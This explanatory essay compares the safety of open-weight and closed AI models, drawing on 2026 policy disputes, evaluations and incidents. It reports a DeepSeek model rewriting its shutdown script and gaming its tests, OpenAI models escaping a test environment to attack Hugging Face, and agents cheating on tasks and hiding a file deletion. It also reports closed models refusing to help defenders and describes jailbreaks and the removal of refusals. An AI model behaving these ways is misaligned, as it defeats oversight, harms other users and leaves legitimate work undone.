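# Are open or closed AI models safer, and which can show that they stay safe under pressure?

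## What are open and closed models, and what does "safer" mean?

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or the DeepSeek chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Software turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights in many rounds of arithmetic, and turns the result back into words. In training, the developer runs the model on enormous numbers of examples and slightly adjusts the weights after each batch, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a model is trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing.

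A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private, so that customers can use it only through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Meta with its Llama series, have put weights online for anyone to download, run and modify. Models released this way are called open-weight, or open for short. People have argued for years about which practice is safer, and they often misunderstand each other because "open" and "safer" each have more than one meaning.

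### What changes when the weights are public

A user who has a copy of the weights can use the model without the developer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five differences that follow from this. More people can access the model. They can customise it much more heavily, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on their own data. They can run it on their own hardware, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to an outside company. The developer cannot take the model back, and by default cannot see how people use it. Researchers can also examine the calculations inside the model, whereas a closed service usually shows them only its answers.

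A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards built into its weights, such as refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Request screening, usage monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can still do after release: monitor usage, cap the number of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Whoever downloads the model can also train the refusals away, which cost a few hundred dollars in the experiments that Toh and Jain cite.

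*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which even well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. A model's licence still applies after the download, but developers struggle to enforce it. The paper also cites an allegation that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

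### One harmful request, three set-ups

Suppose a man asks an AI model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

If the model is closed, the man first needs an account, which the developer can refuse, limit or close. A filter can then block his request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse, as it has been trained to do with harmful requests. If it answers, another filter can check the text on its way out, and the host can also scan the model's written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. Staff can later use the logs to find a pattern across several innocent-looking requests and ban the account. If he has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round the safeguards, they can also change the safeguards for every user at once. Any of these layers can fail, and skilled attackers do get through.

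If the same user uses an open model on its developer's own website, his requests still pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can apply all the safeguards it could apply to a closed model. But if the developer bans him, he can download the model and keep using it.

An attacker who runs an open model on his own machine can use it without an account, filter or log. The only safeguard left is the model's refusal training, and he can reword a request as often as he likes without anyone noticing, or alter the weights until the refusals stop. He can also keep using the old version if the developer publishes a corrected one. He is still limited by the price of hardware, his own lack of skill, the victim's defences and the police, all of which are outside the model.

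Anyone can download the largest open models, but running them takes far more than a home computer. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, one of the strongest open models of summer 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters (in effect, weights), according to *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Someone who wants to use such a model will probably rent computing power or use a company that hosts open models. Kapoor and colleagues observed that a dedicated host knows which models it is running and could agree with the developer to monitor them. So a rented open model may have some of a closed model's safeguards or none, depending on the host.

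One recent test measured how much the server-side layers add, though for a different kind of harm. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that it did so at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. The weights were the same in both cases, and only the software around them differed. However, 12% is still a worrying rate, and a test of one behaviour in one model cannot establish the size of the gap in general. DeepSeek also commissioned the assessment, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

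About a week later, DeepSeek published a risk policy that treats online access and the release of weights separately. A model already cleared for its online service needs another approval before the weights are released, and staff must first test it with the external guardrails off. Chinese authorities' proposed export controls make a similar distinction. They would cover the transfer of certain AI models abroad but not foreigners' use of those models through an app or API, according to a state-media account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

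### The steps between closed and open

Real releases fall on a scale. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven steps, of which people usually call the top four closed.

| Step | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
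| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer built it | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | Olmo (Ai2) |

Fine-tuning through an API makes the distinction between open and closed models less clear, because researchers have used it to remove protections from a closed model. But Toh and Jain point out that the provider can detect this and revoke access.

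The table sorts releases by what the developer hands over, but releases also differ in who receives them. A developer can give weights only to vetted researchers, or widen access in stages so that problems show up while few people have the model. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the US president from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), includes both options. Toh and Jain want public bodies rather than developers to run such a system. Small teaching models would be open to everybody, while only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, through hosted or otherwise controlled access with identity checks and logging. The host would keep its powers over the models whose misuse could do most harm, but whoever does the vetting would gain a great deal of power.

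Open weights are also a weaker standard than open-source AI. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James explains that open-source AI also requires the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled it. Her example is Olmo, from the research institute Ai2. Because outsiders had its full training data and intermediate versions of the model, they could insert new information into the data and watch the model memorise or forget it, which the weights alone do not allow. Someone who has only the weights can find a dangerous answer but will struggle to trace it to the documents behind it. James Landay, a director of the Stanford institute, calls open weights without the rest "open distribution". The Initiative campaigns for open source and so has a stake in this ranking, but the distinction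 matters in practice because many models that the press calls open source, including Llama, do not meet the standard.

### Three meanings of "safer"

A model can be safer because it is harder to misuse. The ransomware request tests this kind of safety, and a hosted model has a clear advantage here because it has more layers of protection.

"Safer" can also refer to how a model behaves when nobody intends harm, such as whether it deceives its user or resists being shut down during an ordinary task. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive and one that also tends to. Publishing a model's weights lets many more people study it for such problems, but it also means nobody can switch off every copy. Publication does not by itself change the model's ability or tendency to deceive.

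Dependence on a few firms is another risk. Landay grants that closed models are not necessarily less safe in the moment, but he worries that a few firms decide who gets access to them, at what price, and with whose values built in. He points to the US Commerce Department order that forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models fully offline in 2026, cutting off the people who relied on them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies made a related argument about competition in an open letter that July. Kapoor and colleagues also warn of monoculture, in which many products rely on one model and a single flaw can affect them all, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws affected the many computers with Intel and ARM-based processors. Open weights only partly solve these problems, because a popular open model can also pass its flaws on to everyone who builds on it.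 Kapoor and colleagues concede, too, that open weights are unlikely to reduce the dominance of a few chip makers.

These aims can conflict. The power to withdraw a model everywhere protects the public if the model turns out to be dangerous, but using it cut off Anthropic's customers.

### Marginal risk

Two people who mean the same thing by "safer" can still disagree because they compare a release with different alternatives. An open model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds little danger if people can find the same facts with a search engine. Marginal risk is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it, given the other models and tools people already have.

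Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step method in February 2024. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, establishes how much of this harm occurs without open models, and identifies existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models make things worse, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and sets out the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In two trial analyses of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers and defenders had long had similar tools. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and there were already real victims.

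NTIA adopted a stricter version of the concept that July. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed models, smaller models and other technologies, and greater for future open models than for those already available. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency considered three options: restrict open weights, monitor them while building the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. It recommended against restrictions for the time being because it concluded that the evidence was not enough to determine whether they were warranted, or to rule them out for the future.

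That conclusion is now out of date, because President Trump rescinded the underlying executive order in January 2025 and the models have changed. NTIA wrote that no existing model gave would-be makers of biological or chemical weapons more help than the internet did. But Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

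The concept has weaknesses that its users admit. Kapoor and colleagues note that it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. NTIA noted that proof of a risk may arrive only after the release, when nobody can undo it. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions compound. If each new open model adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it, every release looks modest, but after ten of them the risk has grown by 63%. Under DeepSeek's new policy, a model weaker than the best existing open model in a given risk area is released under standard procedures, while one that equals or beats it needs further analysis and a committee's approval. The policy is vulnerable to compounding because each stronger model that the committee approves becomes the baseline for the next.

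### Four kinds of pressure

A safeguard that works in a test without pressure may fail in use, and four kinds of pressure explain much of the difference. The first is attack, which means any deliberate attempt to defeat the safeguards, including jailbreaks, tampering (changing the weights so that the safeguards stop working) and theft. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run it as freely as anyone can run an open model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025. The second is competition, which may lead a developer to test less or publish sooner because a rival has. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model after minimal evaluation, even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release.

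Deadlines reduce testing time even when no rival is close, but developers can move them. 刘 reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January to gain time for safeguards. A missed test does more harm when the weights are public, because the developer cannot repair copies that others have downloaded, while a host can repair its service the following week. Safeguards can also fail without an attacker, as when a customer's fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals or an engineer breaks a filter with a routine update. On a closed service, both the mistake and its repair can reach every customer at once. In an open model, the mistake can persist in copies that the developer cannot find.

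## Why do some people trust open models more, and others closed ones?

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model behind the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but generally ahead of the others the company had tested. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert estimated that the capability gap, the time open models take to match closed ones, had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine.

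The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google, OpenAI and SpaceX signed over the weekend, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, not including Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), and Moonshot published the weights late the same day, according to Caixin Global (2026).

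The letter and Amodei's reply agree on more than the quarrel around them suggested. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He also opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, arguing that a ban would not stop attackers because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which it could train in secret without publishing anything.

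They still disagree about models that do have dangerous capabilities. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. If so, Amodei's praise may soon no longer apply to the strongest open models. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

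### The case for open models

Supporters of open models assume that every model has faults its developer missed. They expect outsiders to find more of these faults if they can run the model themselves and examine its calculations. If somebody then fixes what they find, an open model should end up safer than one that only its developer can inspect. Supporters also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

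They also argue that network defenders need models about as capable as the advanced AI that attackers already use, and need to be sure that nobody will refuse them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions and contain the intrusion, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

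This is good evidence that a safeguard can block a defender during an attack. It is weaker evidence that defenders need published weights, because a closed developer could give vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, roughly as Anthropic already does with its Mythos model. But a defender who was not vetted before the attack may have to wait for approval during it, and the provider can refuse. One incident is not enough to determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights overall.

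Another argument for open models is that they reduce dependence on a single provider. An organisation with its own copy can keep working through a breach, a faulty update or a government order that affects all of a closed provider's customers. But it must secure and maintain that copy itself, which brings other risks.

### Why a model is harder to fix than software

The signatories rely heavily on the history of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which now supports most of the internet. Auguste Kerckhoffs applied the idea behind it to military ciphers in 1883, writing that a good system should cause no trouble even if the enemy steals it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it because a designer who does so feels safer than he is and misses criticism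 that would have improved the design. This objection applies to closed models, since many of their safeguards stop working if someone steals the weights.

*Increased security through open source* (2008) sets out the usual security argument for open-source software, that different users find different bugs and can fix them without waiting for the seller. Evidence at the time suggested that patches for open-source programs came out almost twice as fast as those for closed ones. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Schneier, who noted that openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly.

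Faults in AI models are harder to fix than faults in ordinary software. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in detail. Most software patches change a few lines of code, and an automatic update can deliver them to every user. A model's answers all come from billions of numbers acting together, so developers can't remove a particular harmful answer by correcting a line of code. They can train the model a little further to suppress the fault, but this often fails, and sometimes it only makes the fault harder to detect. To be certain of removing it, they would have to retrain the model from scratch, which costs too much to do after every discovery. Even a retrained model could produce harmful text that no one had thought to test for.

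Even if the developer produces a better version, it has no established way to send it to people who downloaded the old one, and the new version may break the set-up of those who have fine-tuned their copies. People also have less reason to install it than a company has to patch its software, because the patch protects the company itself. The man who wants ransomware, from the earlier example, gains nothing from a version that refuses him, and his victims may never have used the model.

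The comparison with software works better for some faults than for others. If hidden text on a web page can trick an AI shopping assistant into buying the wrong product, the assistant's owner bears the loss and has a strong reason to install a fix. Zingg and colleagues also accept that public review can help with the ordinary code around a model, such as the scripts that load it, some of which have been malicious.

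Closed weights are just as hard to repair as open ones, but the developer of a closed model can put a new filter in front of them or retire the old version for everybody. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argued that publishing software usually favours defenders because patches are easy to make, usually solve the whole problem and spread automatically, but doubted that the same was true of highly capable AI. So although outsiders may well find more faults in an open model, and its developer can use their findings to improve the next one, those findings do much less to protect people from the copies already in circulation.

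### The case for closed models

People who trust closed models more assume that some users will try to do harm and that no safeguard will stop all of them. They conclude that the developer needs to keep hosting the model so that it can monitor its use and withdraw it if necessary. A developer can also later publish a harmless model that it wrongly kept closed, but it cannot take back a dangerous one that it has published.

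Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 follows this reasoning. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present. The company instead tried to ensure that successful jailbreaks either had narrow effects or took a lot of resources to find, and it kept customer data for 30 days to detect and stop the ones that worked. Customers disliked the data retention, and many complained that the safeguards blocked too much.

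According to the same statement, the government order that led to the recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. The order barred only foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, but Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone.

It is doubtful that the recall made anyone safer. The government feared that hostile users could get round the safeguards. Anthropic answered that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that access to Fable 5 returned about two and a half weeks later. If Anthropic was right about the evidence, a model with hundreds of millions of users went offline because of a weak finding. Anthropic objected to the way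 officials had reached the decision, but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. Constantin sees an inconsistency because, in her view, Anthropic's protest was the open letter's argument made on its own behalf, but that comparison goes too far.

The case for closed models also assumes that the developer is competent and honest enough to use its control well. The Hugging Face break-in counts against that assumption, because OpenAI still controlled the models that carried it out. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) sees one advantage even in that case, which is that Hugging Face knew which company to hold responsible. The victim of an altered open model running on an unknown machine may be unable to find out who is responsible.

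### The argument from concentration of power

Some supporters of open models would still favor them even if closed models proved harder to misuse. They expect people to depend on AI for much of their work and knowledge, which would give whoever controls access to the models great power over everyone else. They think it is dangerous for a few firms, or a government that can give those firms orders, to hold that power, even if they never lose control of a model. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, describes the choice as living as "free yeomen" or as "corporate serfs". Users can own a model with open weights, but the developer of a closed model may change the terms on which they use it.

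This concern is older than Kimi K3. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of safety research, cites a 2023 essay by Howard, who compared open AI to the Enlightenment and trusted decentralised control. On this view, central regulation meant to make AI safe could instead strengthen the companies that build it, if only the largest could afford to follow the rules and their competitors were forced out.

Open weights loosen this control. A user with enough computing power can keep running a published model whatever its developer or a foreign government decides. Users without that hardware also benefit, because several companies can host the same open model and a dissatisfied customer can switch hosts without changing models.

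It is less clear how far open models spread power. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on systems of 64 or more AI chips, which few organisations own. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that limited access to computing power keeps influence with a small group even if the models are open. Research cited in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that closed models still accounted for 80% of use and 95% of revenue, although open ones cost much less to deploy. Zingg and colleagues observe that a country can keep a downloaded model indefinitely but will depend on others for newer abilities unless it learns to train its own. A company that publishes one model can also keep the next one private.

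The argument therefore supports open weights as a partial protection, mainly against losing access to a model people already use. It does not settle how much extra misuse is worth accepting in return. Someone who thinks a few firms will soon control most of the economy may accept a lot, while someone who expects AI-assisted biological attacks may accept very little.

### Who profits

Nearly everyone in the July dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, so each additional model can bring it customers, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. Artzi adds that Nvidia benefits if many firms build models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public as cheap open rivals threatened their margins.

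Moonshot had its own commercial reasons to publish Kimi K3's weights. Three days after unveiling the model, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that a company in this position can release open weights to reach customers through other firms' hardware, while still selling access itself. US limits on chip exports to China make this strategy more attractive.

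David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* (2026). Amodei acknowledges that a ban on open models would shield American AI companies from competition, but denies that this was ever his aim. IDC (2026), a market research firm, mentions reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the government to restrict open models built by unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This restriction would be narrower than a ban but could still remove some of their strongest rivals. People have suspected closed developers' motives for years. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected everyone to eventually see that open-sourcing AI was unwise,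 while other observers noticed that developers became secretive around the time their models became profitable.

These interests make the list of signatures poor evidence, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong. OpenAI signed in the same month that its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". The concessions are better evidence, because chip sellers who admit that released weights are beyond control, or a seller of closed models who praises free ones, are speaking against their own interests.

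Artzi, who discloses that he works at Google DeepMind and that his academic research relies on open models, thinks people arguing over motives have overlooked the harder problem of how to pay for open models. Volunteers can write software with little more than their time, but training a large model requires expensive hardware and energy. If the accusations of distillation are true, which some people doubt, open developers have been relying on research that closed developers paid for. Strong open models might then become scarcer if the closed companies ran short of money.

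### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run, but he would not spend political effort on banning them now because he expects warning signs first. The best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, so the companies and the public should see a dangerous ability before it appears in a model anyone can download. He also expects criminals to start with smaller attacks. If they use open models for hacks that cost billions of dollars, he thinks governments will react long before the internet collapses.

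He extends this, less confidently, to biological weapons. Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups has a median death toll of zero, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack that killed two people instead of one would then be enough to prompt a ban. He thinks waiting for a small first incident would be a mistake with superintelligent AI, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to take over. Even in that case, he thinks open models add only limited danger because closed models are ahead of them, provided that somebody has learned to make the closed ones safe.

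Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare and AI improves so quickly that there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. Lambert's estimate of the gap strengthens this objection, since three to five months leave less time to react than six.

A ban passed after the first serious attack would stop new releases, but the model used in that attack would remain on thousands of computers, along with every other model published before the ban. This follows from what the letter's signatories concede. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the warning comes before any released model is strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

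## Is "open or closed" the wrong question?

Several writers think open versus closed is the wrong comparison. They would ask whether the developer of every model can show that it is safe and keep it safe. Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models is a step in this direction.

The argument has four premises. Open models differ widely from one another, and so do closed ones, so we can infer little about a particular model from the label. People use a whole system, including the filters and monitoring around the weights, so testing the weights alone can mislead. A system that was safe at release can become unsafe later. A developer profits from calling its model safe, so its safety claims are weak evidence unless outsiders can check them.

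No single author makes the whole argument, but Özcan and colleagues come closest. They reject the choice between open and closed, and want release decisions to depend on demonstrated safety, "not ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure". They note that some of the ten most downloaded open text models of July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, which makes a single verdict on open models implausible. They also complain that nobody outside a company can verify whether it follows its safety framework, or whether the framework works.

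In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI calls for repeated testing because one-off outside tests do not track changes over time. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, argue that conflicts of interest make it naive to take the leading developers at face value when they recommend safety policy. Speed gets less attention, although Özcan and colleagues say that formal international standards, such as ISO certification, develop too slowly for AI. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose steering committee includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, lists separate principles for validated deployment, resilience to attack, assurance while a system runs, interruptibility and legibility. Together, these principles overlap with many of the demands above.

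### How much do models with the same label differ?

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which helps to answer this question. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Each scenario has variants that every model attempts five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

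Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Among closed models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. The four open models fell between 16.6% and 44.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot near the bottom.

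The range for closed models therefore contains the whole range for open ones, which supports the premise. But knowing only whether a model was open or closed would still have helped predict how much it cheated. At least nine of the 16 closed models cheated less than the best open model, and only two cheated more than the worst.

The difference probably comes from training, not closed weights, and results vary greatly even within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A buyer who relies on the developer's name instead of the open or closed label can therefore still make a bad choice.

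Some of the small differences in ranking may be due to chance. The margin of error for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place among the leaders is uncertain, although it clearly cheats less than Grok 4.7. Four open models are also too few to represent all open models.

The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take over an agent. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time in a test with 15 attempts. Calling a model "safe" therefore means little without specifying the harm. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia.

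### The same weights with and without filters

The best evidence for the premise about whole systems is the DeepSeek test in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), in which filters cut the rate of shutdown-script rewriting from 40% to 12%. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests. They agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings.

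Concordia tested the model through an API for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 范 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the most advanced open and closed models in all five areas. For example, it could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not complete a full attack on a real online target on its own.

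Its resistance to misuse was much less reassuring. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's filters improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, so in at least one area they recovered less than half of the lost points. Concordia warned that lower dangerous capability does not mean lower risk in deployment.

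The exact shutdown figures should be read with some caution because the model often detected that it was in a test, especially in the tests of shutdown resistance, and sometimes looked up answers or exploited flaws in the test environment. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, adds that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests and not in live use. But these problems can't easily explain all the differences across the five areas, and those differences support the premise that the software around the weights matters a great deal.

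However, the premise that we should judge the system people use needs amending, because an open model becomes part of many systems. Some have no filters, and others use weights altered so that the model no longer refuses harmful requests. Concordia's results without filters are for the original weights, so they don't show the worst case.

Whether a model is open or closed matters because it determines which systems need testing. A fair assessment would have to cover every system that a release makes likely. For a closed model, these are the developer's service, any versions offered to selected customers, and perhaps a stolen copy. For an open model, they include altered copies from the first day.

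### What "demonstrate", "sustain", "quickly" and "transparently" could mean

The definitions below turn each of the argument's main terms into something an outsider could measure. If the terms stay vague, the argument is easy to agree with, and any developer can call its model demonstrably safe.

| Term | What the developer has to do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate | Make a specific claim about a specific system, and let testers with no stake in the result try to refute it | The failure rate for a named harm and a stated amount of attacker effort, with its margin of error |
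| Sustain | Keep that result despite attacks, competition, deadlines and accidents | The change in the failure rate when testers repeat the test after updates and months of use, including on altered copies |
| Quickly | Produce evidence in time to affect decisions, and correct faults soon after somebody reports them | Days from release to published evidence; days from a report to a working fix, and the share of copies in use that receive it |
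| Transparently | Let outsiders check the claims without needing the developer's approval | The share of safety claims that an outsider could test again |

A demonstration of safety has to specify the attacker's effort because small failure rates add up over repeated attempts. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, single attempts to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have about a 76% chance (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because attackers learn from failures and some requests are harder than others, so real attempts are not independent. The host of a closed model may also ban the attacker long before the hundredth attempt.

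Even a perfect test score is limited evidence of safety. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The test must also measure what it is meant to. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that cheats can seem to have an ability it lacks, and one that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

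A study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, shows why a safeguard must also last. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and attacks on infrastructure. All four refused at first, so a test that stopped there would have passed them. But *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators needed less than 12 hours on each platform to get information that GAO judged viable for planning an attack.

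Evidence can also come too late. DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August 2026, and anyone could download the weights for 104 days before Concordia published its assessment on 25 November. Delay matters for closed models too. If open models trail closed ones by only three to five months, a warning published 104 days after a closed model's release may arrive shortly before an equally capable open model appears.

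Asawa and Gonzalez write that in most outside evaluations today, the developer decides who gets access, when, what information to share, what the tests may cover and how much the public learns. An evaluation is more credible if somebody else decides these things. Publishing the full test has a drawback, though, because developers could train their models on the questions. Gray Swan keeps its test items secret, which protects the test but makes it harder to repeat.

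### Who would demand the evidence?

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer may open a model only as far as it has shown that doing so is safe. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Government institutes such as AISI would take the lead in setting risk thresholds and test methods. A developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

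Their main reason is that each developer now decides for itself. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published, with few restrictions, an update of its R1 model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody could tell without a common test.

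DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 adopts part of this idea. If a model equals the leading closed models in any risk area, the company may publish its weights only after an analysis shows a documented safety margin below the company's red lines. The teams that test models must be independent of those that release them. However, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing the full analysis. The company therefore mostly judges for itself whether it has demonstrated safety.

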